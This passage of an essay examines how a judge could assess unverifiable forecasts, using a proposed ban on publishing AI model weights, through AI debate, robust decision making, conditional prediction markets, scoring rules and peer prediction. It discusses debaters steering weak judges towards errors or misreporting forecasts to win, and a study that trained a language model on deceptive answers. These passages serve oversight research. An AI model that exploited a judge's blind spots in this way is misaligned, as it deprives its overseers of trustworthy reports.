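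A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a typical question. One option is the questions people normally face, but trained debaters may steer towards strange ones, which could fall almost entirely within the small share that people get wrong. The other option is the questions debates actually produce. In debates about F, nearly all the hard questions would be about future cyberattacks, so Bob could mark only about one in a hundred of them, and the judge would give more verdicts. The protocol would then be safe only if people were right about 99% of such questions, which is much harder to believe.

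### How large an error to allow

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone would choose ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that there were roughly two options. In some cases, people could put more resources into getting accurate answers, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and use these to estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", because it sets the limit by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

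Neither option helps much with F. A team of experts with a year to think would catch many careless mistakes, but it would share any mistaken assumption common among experts. UK AISI noted a related problem in its safety case sketch. Researchers can compare human judgment with the truth in fields such as mathematics, but the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answers. UK AISI also left open what level of systematic error would be low enough.

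Wei Dai raised a second worry with an analogy from computer science. Suppose the debate is about whether one program will ever stop running, and people can consult an oracle that answers such questions. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob could reject all of them and Alice would have little chance. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, and the steps in Irving's post suggest that he does. If so, the protocol might give no ruling on almost any specialised question, including many that people can answer.

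Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and these are often close to random, but when someone is manipulating them, their mistakes can all be in the same direction. A debater arguing about F would have good reason to look for mistakes of that kind.

### Staying within the tested range

A judge who declines to rule on F may still be able to rule on why the evidence falls short. This idea came up in a discussion of philosophy beneath UK AISI's safety case sketch. Wei Dai worried that people have no theories in areas such as decision theory that are reliable enough to build into AI. A member of the team replied that Newtonian physics is also strictly wrong, but remains useful because people know the speeds and sizes at which they have tested it. Even if an AI system knew a better theory that people could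 not follow, it could still show them that a question lies beyond the limits of the theory they have.

Wei Dai had objected that people can see that their philosophical theories fail on some questions but cannot say exactly where they are right. He also thought it would be disastrous to build AI that relied on Newtonian physics for every physics question, especially if an adversary could exploit the errors. The team member conceded that the plan limits what people can do with AI, since they would have to ignore the better theory even when the AI knew it. This limit is tolerable only if nobody needs perfect answers to keep up with a competitor.

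Forecasts of cyberattacks seem to fall between physics and philosophy. If the costliest attack on record caused $10 billion in losses, the judge can confirm that F is about an attack 20 times as large, by attackers with tools that nobody had during the period on record. That makes the ruling that "the record of past attacks does not settle F" much easier to check than F itself. But the limits of a model are less sharp here than in physics. A model of ordinary cybercrime might work well for losses of $20 billion and fail at $50 billion, and no experiment this month would show where it starts to fail.

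### When silence favours the status quo

Declining to answer is often the cautious choice in research, because researchers can wait and run another experiment. But when a government faces a deadline, not reaching a verdict usually leaves the existing law in place.

*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) observed that when a problem is too uncertain for methods such as cost-benefit analysis, people often do nothing or make the long-term outlook worse. The same researchers had suggested a reason in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), where they wrote that the poor record of long-range prediction had discouraged policymakers from considering effects more than a few months or years ahead.

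The lack of a verdict need not favour open release. If the ban were already law and the debate were about repealing it, having no verdict would keep the ban in place. Two countries with identical evidence could therefore end up with opposite policies because they started with different laws. The debater defending the existing law also has an easier task, since it only has to show that nobody can tell how large the danger is, not that the danger is small.

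Courts face a similar problem in negligence cases, where a jury may have to decide whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's mistake, which nobody can observe. The law sets a burden of proof, so everyone knows in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A government could similarly decide before the debate whether doubt about F should count for or against the ban. That choice depends on which mistake the government would rather make, so it belongs in the value branch.

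### A decision that needs no verdict

Sometimes the government can decide well without knowing whether F or C is true. Suppose officials value the loss to open research at $4 billion, not the $12 billion in the earlier example. The ban is worth having if the damage it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost. If Δ is the cut in the chance of a $200 billion attack, the ban pays when

Δ × $200 billion > $4 billion,

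which means a cut of more than 2 percentage points. C says the cut is at least 5 points, but the decision does not depend on that. If every estimate that the debaters and outside experts are willing to defend lies between 3 and 8 points, they all support the ban, and the judge does not have to choose among them. If the estimates run from 0 to 8 points, some support the ban and others do not, so the disagreement still matters.

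The test can help the debaters concentrate on whether the cut could be less than 2 points, rather than on whether it is 5 or 7. It can also show how much the answer depends on values. With estimates from 3 to 8 points, the ban is worthwhile for anyone who values the loss to open research at less than $6 billion, and not worthwhile for anyone who values it at more than $16 billion. Between those figures, including at $12 billion, the decision depends on which estimate is right. A judge could report all of this to officials without ruling on C.

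This calculation doesn't require a probability for any of the estimates, but it assumes that the true figure lies within the range. Experts may share a mistake that makes all their estimates too high. A debater who wants the ban also has a reason to dismiss any estimate below 2 points as unreasonable, and a judge who agrees has in effect ruled on C.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND, a policy research organisation, developed a more general method for decisions like this, called robust decision making. They asked which actions today will serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Analysts use computers to examine a very large number of plausible futures, then look for near-term policies that do reasonably well across them. The researchers' main example was sustainable development, where forecasts for a century ahead are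 especially unreliable.

Unlike methods that minimise expected cost, robust decision making does not need a probability for each future. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this as one of the approach's strengths, because such probabilities can be uncertain or subjective. Analysts aim for a satisfactory policy with low regret, which is the difference between how well a policy turns out and how well the best available policy would have done in the same future. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly contrasts robustness with the search for a single best option.

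The table shows the regret, in billions of dollars, of four policies in three possible futures. It uses the $4 billion cost from above and assumes that a ban's cost and benefit are both proportional to its length.

| Policy | Five-year ban would cut risk by 0 points | By 3 points | By 8 points | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Five-year ban | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One-year ban, renewed only if it is worth the cost | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
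| One-year ban, never renewed | 0.8 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

The largest possible regret is smaller with the five-year ban than with no ban, so a government that wanted to avoid its worst mistakes would prefer the ban, even though the estimates run from 0 to 8 points. A one-year ban with a good review does better still. This fits the advice of Popper and colleagues to design policies that can change with circumstances, such as a climate policy with a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

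But the one-year ban's advantage depends on the review. Nobody can observe how much risk the ban removes, so officials would have to use an early indicator, which has the weaknesses described earlier. If they let the ban lapse when it was working well, the regret could reach $9.6 billion. The ranking also depends on which futures the analysts include. If the largest plausible cut in risk were 3 points instead of 8, the largest regret from having no ban would be $2 billion, and the five-year ban would look worse than doing nothing.

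Robust decision making could give debaters a more suitable job than predicting 2035. One debater would propose a policy, and the other would search for conditions under which it does badly. Analysts already do something similar in a step called scenario discovery, where they look for combinations of simulation inputs under which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies it to plans for reducing stress in Copenhagen.

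A judge can check much of what such a search finds. For example, the debater against the ban might describe a future in which criminals stop using open-weight models and steal closed ones. The judge can run the simulation and confirm that in that case the ban would cost $4 billion and prevent nothing. The debater for the ban will reply that laboratories guard their weights too well for such thefts to happen often. To decide whether that future belongs in the analysis, the judge has to estimate how easily criminals could replace open-weight models, which was one of the main uncertainties in C.

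## Do conditional forecasts show what a policy would cause?

A debate with separate branches for facts and values resembles a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Futarchy*. His slogan is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. Voters would elect representatives to define national welfare and measure it afterwards. People would bet in markets on which policies would raise it, and a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

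He argues that many harmful policies had well-informed critics before they passed, but that no existing system reliably takes such people's views into account. In a market, anyone who can correct a mistaken price can profit, and those who are often wrong lose their money. As evidence, he cites racetrack odds that improve on racing experts' predictions and orange juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts. A longer version of the proposal, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), works through 33 design issues.

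The races and the weather do not depend on what a government decides after reading the forecasts. C is about the effect of such a decision, so Hanson's scheme needs markets that compare two futures.

### A pair of conditional markets

For the ban on publishing model weights, the government would open two markets. A contract in the first pays $1 if the government imposes the ban and the $200 billion attack happens by 2035. If the government decides against the ban, the operator cancels every trade and returns the money. The second market works the same way for the case without a ban, and the operator cancels its trades if the ban passes.

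The operator has to cancel one market because nobody will ever see what would have happened under the other decision. Refunds also keep the chance of the ban out of the price. If *b* is the chance that the ban passes and a trader pays *x* for a contract, the expected profit is

*b* × (P(attack | ban) − *x*).

This is zero when *x* equals P(attack | ban), the probability of an attack given the ban, whatever the value of *b*. Without refunds, a low price might only mean that traders expected the ban to fail.

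A judge can ask two debaters for the same pair of probabilities without running a market. The judge may then be tempted to settle C by subtraction, accepting it if the forecast without the ban is at least 5 percentage points higher.

### How a useful ban can look harmful

Subtraction can give the wrong answer because governments do not impose bans at random. P(attack | ban) is the chance of an attack in futures where the government chooses a ban, often because it sees a serious threat. C depends on P(attack | do(ban)), which is how statisticians write the chance of an attack if someone imposed the ban regardless of the circumstances.

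Suppose the world is in one of two states, and the debaters do not know which.

| | High threat | Low threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the ban passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of attack without the ban | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of attack with the ban | 20% | 3% |

The ban lowers the risk in both states. The overall effect of imposing it is

- with the ban: 40% × 20% + 60% × 3% = 9.8%
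- without the ban: 40% × 30% + 60% × 5% = 15%.

The cut is 5.2 points, so C is true.

The conditional forecasts are very different. The ban passes in the high-threat state with probability 40% × 80% = 32%, and in the low-threat state with probability 60% × 20% = 12%. About 73% of the futures with a ban are therefore high-threat, compared with 14% of those without one. This gives

- P(attack | ban) = (32% × 20% + 12% × 3%) / 44% = 15.4%
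- P(attack | no ban) = (8% × 30% + 48% × 5%) / 56% = 8.6%.

A judge who subtracted one forecast from the other would wrongly conclude that the ban raises the risk by nearly 7 points. Both forecasts are correct, but the ban's passage is a sign of danger, and this raises the forecast more than the ban's protection lowers it.

F is open to the same confusion. "Without a ban" could mean that nobody is allowed to impose one, in which case the risk is 15%, or that the government decides it does not need one, in which case the risk is 8.6%. Two debaters who agreed on everything in the table could give different answers because they read the phrase differently.

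Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe this problem for US mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. High death rates make a mandate more likely, so a forecaster who is convinced that mandates save lives could still predict more deaths given a mandate. Conditional forecasts can also differ when the decision has no effect. In an invented example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States would be 2 in 7 whichever of two candidates were made president, but the chance given a win by one candidate differs from the chance given a win by the other.

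Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias, and his post of that name gives an example in which traders know only roughly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows exactly. Market prices favor keeping the executive, even though the company's expected value, given what the traders know, is higher without one. Hanson built this example as a worst case, and in most of the other patterns he tried, prices favored the better choice. This is somewhat reassuring about decisions in general, but less so about bans on dangerous technology, because the danger that leads a government to act is also a main cause of the outcome.

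### Letting the market decide

According to Hanson's post, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that market prices don't reflect. He proposes either letting the prices determine the decision or letting officials trade on what they know.

The blogger Dynomight argued in June 2025 that the bias can survive even then. Suppose two markets are open, one on each of two coins. When the markets close, the operator flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to find out, before the markets close, which side it lands on. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the operator will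 flip it, and the traders will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned this into a real market. The rules were the same, and the organiser revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before trading closed. Dynomight reported that traders bid coin B far above coin A before the announcement, although everyone knew that A had the better chance of heads. The prices were correct by the time trading closed.

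Theory predicts a very high price before the announcement. Suppose that once everyone knows the truth, the market still picks the wrong coin 5% of the time. A contract on B then breaks even at

(59% × 95%) / (59% × 95% + 41% × 5%) = 96%,

or 96 cents, instead of the 59 cents that its chance of heads would justify.

The experiment gave traders a full day to correct the prices. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the error could last until the markets closed. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets immediately, a 2 reveals coin B's nature, and any other number changes nothing. The markets are therefore equally likely to close before or after the announcement. In 200 such markets, about 100 would close first, and B would land heads in 59 of them. In the other 100, B would be the heads coin 59 times, and traders would get refunds the other 41 times.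 Contracts on B would pay out in 118 of the 159 cases without refunds, so they would be worth 74 cents.

Half the time, then, the market would close early and choose B. That matters little when the two coins are at 59% and 60%. But if B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its price would be 62 cents by the same reasoning, and the market would still choose it over A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He blames the order of events, in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and then someone decides. Organisers can avoid this by announcing the decision time shortly beforehand and letting insiders trade. If they do not know when they will want to decide, they can open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

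Some defenders of decision markets also reply that a government needs only the right ranking, and can tolerate wrong prices for policies it will reject. That reply holds if no news can arrive before the decision, because a trader who pushed coin B's price above coin A's at the last moment would cause the operator to flip coin B, and would be left with contracts worth only 59 cents. But the ranking was wrong in the delayed coin market and in the forecasts about the ban. The government may need to know the size of the effect as well, to weigh the ban's benefit against the loss to open research.

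A debate can meet some of Hanson's conditions if the judge hears all the evidence, closes the debate and rules at once. But if officials then read a secret intelligence report before deciding on the ban, their decision will again depend on something the debaters did not know.

### Forecasters who can influence the decision

The forecasters so far have reported honestly or followed the odds, but they may also gain by lying about one policy so that the government chooses another. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The latest market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance.

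The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest about both options, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point under a quadratic scoring rule.

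In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper, Chen and colleagues prove that a market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option if and only if each option has some chance of being chosen. Let *d*ₐ be the chance that the government takes action *a*, and let *s*ₐ be the expert's expected score for a forecast about that action under a proper scoring rule. The organiser divides the score for the chosen action by its chance of being chosen. The expert's total expected score is then

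Σ *d*ₐ × (*s*ₐ / *d*ₐ) = Σ *s*ₐ,

where the sum covers all the actions. The chances cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing them and does best by forecasting each action honestly. The cost is that unlikely actions carry huge scores. If the government leaves the ban a 1% chance, the organiser must multiply any score for forecasts about the ban by 100, and the possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

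### Leaving some decisions to chance

Random decisions also solve the first problem, because a lottery's choice of policy doesn't depend on the threat. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes cancelling the markets 99.9% of the time and letting the government use the prices however it likes. ("EDT" is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.) The other 0.1% of the time, a lottery chooses the policy and the bets count. Traders would then price the ban at 9.8 cents and no ban at 15 cents, because the lottery picks the ban equally often in both states of the world.

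The bets must be conditional on the decision being made by lottery. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that a system would otherwise accept, which sacrifices less than randomly adopting policies it had rejected. A reader of his post asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. The ban example shows why it would. If the no-ban market includes ordinary rejections, its forecast rises only from 8.6% to 9.1%, and the ban still looks harmful. If it counts only random rejections, the forecast is 23.2%, because most of these cases come from the high-threat state. The forecast with the ban is 15.4%, so the ban cuts the risk by 7.8 points. This is the ban's true average effect in the cases where the government would have imposed it, and it is larger than the 5.2 points in C.

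Rare lotteries give traders little reason to do research. If an ordinary market needs a $10,000 subsidy to attract enough traders, a market that counts 0.1% of the time needs $10 million. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* answers that an insurer could cover this for slightly more than $10,000, since it would rarely have to pay. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a similar way to move the risk to a third party. A commenter on the insurance proposal suggested running 1,000 markets and randomly choosing one to count, so that traders could use the same money in all of them. Others objected that traders could earn more by leaving their money in safe investments, and that someone trying to manipulate the prices would almost always get a refund.

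The average cost to the government could be small. If the loss to open research is worth $4 billion, as in an earlier example, the ban has a net benefit of about $6.4 billion. With a 0.1% chance of a lottery that rejects the ban half the time, the expected loss is $3.2 million. It would be harder for ministers to keep their promise. If the lottery rejected the ban when they believed an attack was likely, they would have to go without it and explain to voters that the decision was random. If everyone expects them to back out, the market's forecasts no longer show what the ban would cause.

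A lottery would make P(attack | ban) the right quantity to forecast, but the government would still have to wait until 2035 for a single outcome to score forecasts against.

### Getting advice without a lottery

A government that refuses to randomise its choice of policy can ask for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme can strictly encourage an expert to recommend a policy honestly and to estimate honestly its overall value to the government, but not to forecast other details of the outcome honestly, such as the chance of an attack. Rewarding accuracy on those details would make the expert favour policies with predictable results. For example, an expert paid by Brier score could get a perfect score by recommending a policy certain to cause an attack and forecasting the attack at 100%.

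Their solution is to give the expert something like shares in the result, so the expert earns more when the government does better. This works for a company with a share price. For the ban, someone would first have to decide how to weigh an attack against the loss to open research, which is the value question in V. The expert's pay would then depend on an answer from the value branch, even if the expert were asked only about facts.

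A government can learn more by using two forecasters. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives each forecaster its own accuracy score minus the other's. Suppose both know the true chances. If one persuades the government to choose a more predictable policy, both accuracy scores improve equally, so neither forecaster gains. Each can gain only by being more accurate than the other. Hudson proves that with suitable decision rules, the government always learns its best option and the true forecast for that option, without a lottery. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

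The arrangement resembles a debate, but it rewards debaters by their margin of victory instead of giving a prize for the better score. This removes the incentive, described earlier, to misreport a forecast in order to win. Against an honest opponent, a debater that misreports its forecast may still be likely to win narrowly, but its expected margin is negative.

But Hudson's main proofs assume that both forecasters know the same true probabilities, while debaters usually disagree about F because they have different beliefs. His experiments were simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes. Forecasts for rejected policies may also be inaccurate, so the government could learn the risk under the policy it chose without learning the difference that C describes. And the scheme removes only the incentives that the score creates. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes the broader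 problem, in which a stake in the decision corrupts a proper score. Debaters would have such a stake if developers also rewarded them for winning the argument over the ban.

### Asking about a ban imposed immediately

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a policy takes effect immediately, with everything else equal in the short run, as Karger and colleagues do. Forecasters asked about a mask mandate, for example, can then concentrate on what masks would do, without having to consider what political events would lead to the mandate.

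The comparison also needs careful wording. Karger and colleagues subtract the forecast that assumes the policy from the overall chance of the outcome, but they point out that the overall chance includes cases where the government adopts the policy later. In the ban example, the overall chance of an attack is 11.6%, which takes into account the 44% chance that the ban passes. Subtracting 9.8% leaves an effect of only 1.8 points, which would make C seem false. They mention the alternative of asking for a separate forecast that assumes the policy is not implemented immediately. For C, the judge would have to go further and ask for a forecast that assumes no ban at any time before the end of 2035.

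If the ban began in a year, forecasters would also have to consider every way the world could change before then, and how well the ban would work in each case.

Even with an immediate ban, the phrase "all else equal" doesn't specify how well the ban would be enforced. A government that imposed it without political support might enforce it badly. If one debater assumed strong enforcement and the other weak, their forecasts would differ even if they agreed about the technology.

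Organisers can also score an answer in a way that does not match the question's wording. Suppose the question asks about an imposed ban, but the organisers score it only if the government later adopts the ban in the usual way. A debater that wants the lowest expected Brier loss should then report 15.4%, whatever the question says, because the ban is more likely to pass when the threat is high. If the government never adopts the ban, there is no outcome to score. Karger and colleagues instead reward forecasters by comparing their answers with other forecasters' answers, which raises separate problems.

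### How to put the question to two debaters

A judge can combine these remedies by describing a lottery that nobody has to hold. For C, the question might read:

> Suppose a lottery this month chooses between two policies. The first immediately bans publishing the weights of the most capable AI models for five years, with the enforcement set out in the bill. Under the second, no such ban takes effect before the end of 2035. Everything up to the draw is the same in both cases. Under each policy, what is the chance of an attack by the end of 2035 that uses an open-weight model and costs at least $200 billion?

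"Up to the draw" matters because the ban may change what happens afterwards. If the ban would lead criminals to steal closed models, or keep researchers from finding security flaws, those effects belong in the forecast, but the threat that exists today must be the same in both cases.

The judge should then ask for the chance of each state today, high-threat or low-threat, and for the risks within each. In the example, the ordinary conditional forecasts within each state match the causal ones, because nothing else connects the ban to the attack. The debaters may have missed another connection, such as a country's ability to enforce the law, so the judge should also ask what else could both make the ban more likely and change the risk.

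It also helps to ask debaters for the ordinary forecasts, conditional on whether the government chooses the ban. A debater who puts the chance of an attack at 9.8% if a lottery imposes the ban and 15.4% if the government chooses it should be able to explain the difference by how much more likely the government is to choose the ban when the threat is high. If a debater presents the 15.4% as evidence that the ban causes attacks, the opponent can point to the table. The judge can check that the figures are consistent, but they would be just as consistent if the debater had invented the fall from 30% to 20% in the high-threat state and the ban made no difference there.

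## Can agreement among forecasters replace the missing outcome?

Careful wording makes C a clearer question, but it doesn't give forecasters a reason to answer honestly, because nobody can ever score the forecasts for both policies. Peer prediction instead rewards forecasters by comparing their answers with each other, in the hope that those who expect the others to answer carefully and honestly will do best by answering that way too.

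### Predicting the other team

Karger and colleagues proposed a simple version called reciprocal scoring. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and a closer prediction earns a larger prize. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about 2035.

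To show what could go wrong, they imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The forecasters win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreement on any of the three numbers is then an equilibrium, which means nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, Anna loses the prize by saying 500 million, however good her model is.

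Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy equilibria by assumption. Suppose Anna always does the serious work, and the other two know that someone in the group does, though not necessarily who. Suppose also that anyone who does the work expects other careful forecasters to reach the same answer. Then only an answer of 500 million can win the prize, so all three do the work.

The second part of this assumption is doubtful for F. In an earlier example, two careful analysts reached estimates of 5% and 15% by choosing different historical comparisons. Neither could be sure which answer the other would reach.

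### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on ten questions that they could check within weeks. In early June 2021, 1,479 people forecast quantities such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India on June 30. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier scores, and another for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, whatever their accuracy.

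The table gives the median error in each group, on a scale where 0 is the control group's average and lower is better. The first measure uses only each person's middle estimate, while the second also uses their estimates of how high or low the number might be.

| Group | People | Middle estimate | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
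| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control condition. On the first measure, the small difference between reciprocal and Brier scoring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). On the second, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants in the experiment probably expected the superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than they were themselves. That gave them a stronger reason to look for the truth than predicting people like themselves would have. The experiment did not test two equal teams predicting each other, and two debaters of equal ability would have less reason to look for the truth.

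The instructions may also explain some of the improvement, because participants in the reciprocal group read that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann reviews several experiments in which similar assurances made people more truthful, even though they did not know how the scoring worked. An AI system in training responds to the rewards it receives, so such an assurance would not keep it truthful for long if the reward were badly designed.

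### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

The second study used questions much more like C. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated the number under each of 13 options (11 single policies and two bundles), and Karger and colleagues treated the difference between the two estimates as the lives each option would save.

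The teams ranked the options similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They agreed somewhat less on their low and high estimates, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.74. In their combined forecasts, a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with more than 40,000 lives saved, and a $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last.

Later research supported parts of the forecasters' ranking. Sharma and co-authors (2021) studied 114 areas in Europe and found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had expected. They also found some evidence that stricter mask rules worked better than closing schools and universities. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order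 in their question was stricter than most that American states adopted.

This is encouraging, but none of the later studies measured the exact policies in the tournament. The teams' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both could read the same epidemiological models and news reports.

In an anonymous survey, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted to sometimes reporting forecasts that differed from what they believed, though the average difference was only about 15%. Seven also said they had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if they thought it might be wrong.

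### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a scheme that also combines what forecasters know. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees every earlier forecast and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
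3. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. All but the final *k* forecasters earn a score for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.
4. The final *k* forecasters receive a flat fee.

Let *q*′ be the previous forecast, *q* the new one and *r* the last one in the market. The new forecaster earns

*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)).

Suppose a forecaster raises a market's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to 15%. If the market ends at 20%, the forecaster earns about 0.035. If it returns to 10%, the forecaster loses about 0.011.

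The last forecaster is a sensible stand-in for the truth, having seen the most evidence. But two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones, so an earlier forecaster could gain by exaggerating to push later forecasters, including the last, towards certainty. The gap of *k* people is meant to prevent this, since one exaggeration has little effect on the final number if enough people use their own evidence to forecast in between. When each person's private clue points the right way 70% of the time, the formula in the paper requires a gap of six.

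Under the paper's assumptions, honest reporting is then an equilibrium. The scheme also discourages forecasters from all repeating the same number, because nobody would improve on the previous forecast and everyone paid by score would earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested the market on people and called such tests the most important next step.

The main assumption is that the forecasters' private clues are independent once the true answer is fixed, so one misleading clue doesn't make the next more likely to mislead. Suppose six forecasters have all read the same flawed report, and each treats it as new evidence that multiplies the odds of an attack by 7/3. The market's probability would rise from 15% to 97%, although counting the report once would justify only 29%. The last forecaster would confirm the error, and the earlier ones would earn good scores for moving towards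 it.

Claims about chances can violate the assumption even if forecasters share no mistakes. In the last section's example, the threat was either high or low, and an attack was possible at either level. Clues about the threat would remain correlated even if everyone knew that no attack would happen, because there would still be a 33% chance that the threat was high. A market on the threat level itself might work better, because the clues could be independent once the level was fixed. The judge would then need separate estimates of the risk at each level.

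### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI systems. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns a reward if its answer made the first one easier to predict:

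ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

For example, if the weak model's estimate rises from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer reveals more about what other participants will write than a misleading one does.

The researchers collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, with known answers that they hid from the scoring method. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from a model with only 135 million parameters, but they worked better than direct grades from a judge model with 7 billion.

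Peer prediction also worked with weak scorers, even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times their size. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model has to rely more on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more.

If this held for today's much stronger models, it would suit debate well, which also relies on a judge weaker than the debaters. But the method's success depended heavily on the subject. Its average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Arguments about F and C involve history, politics and criminal behaviour, so the results in mathematics may be a poor guide.

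The method also needs enough honest participants. In one test with four copies of a model, deception lowered a copy's score when only one was deceptive but raised it when two were. The method worked better with a smaller scoring model. A debate has only two sides, so one deceptive debater is half the group.

In the theory behind the method, an honest answer is one that matches what the participant believes. If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. A large and varied group can make up for some differences in those beliefs. The result does not require any of the models' beliefs to be true.

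### When everyone is wrong by the same amount

The model behind reciprocal scoring does assume that forecasters' evidence is right on average. Karger and colleagues let θ stand for the best possible forecast. Each forecaster does some research and gets a signal equal to θ plus a random error, and the errors average zero. A forecaster who reports *f* when the average report is *f̄* has a payoff of

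−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − cost of effort,

where α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for closeness. In this model forecasters do best by reporting their own signals, and a larger prize makes them work harder to get good ones.

Now suppose every signal is also wrong by the same amount, *b*. Forecaster *i* sees θ + *b* + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the random error. Nobody can see *b*, so everyone still reports their signal. In a large group the random errors cancel, and the average report is θ + *b*. The distance that determines the prize is therefore

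*f* − *f̄* = (θ + *b* + εᵢ) − (θ + *b*) = εᵢ.

The shared error *b* cancels out, so forecasters who all report the truth plus *b* collect the full prize, as they would if *b* were zero. Their forecasts are also equally close together in both cases, so a judge who looks at how well they agree will see nothing wrong.

A forecaster who discovered the error would lose by correcting all of it, because reporting θ while everyone else reports θ + *b* reduces the prize by π*b*². The forecaster does best by reporting θ + *b*π/(α + π). If the prize has three times the weight of the truth (π = 3α), the forecaster will correct only a quarter of the error.

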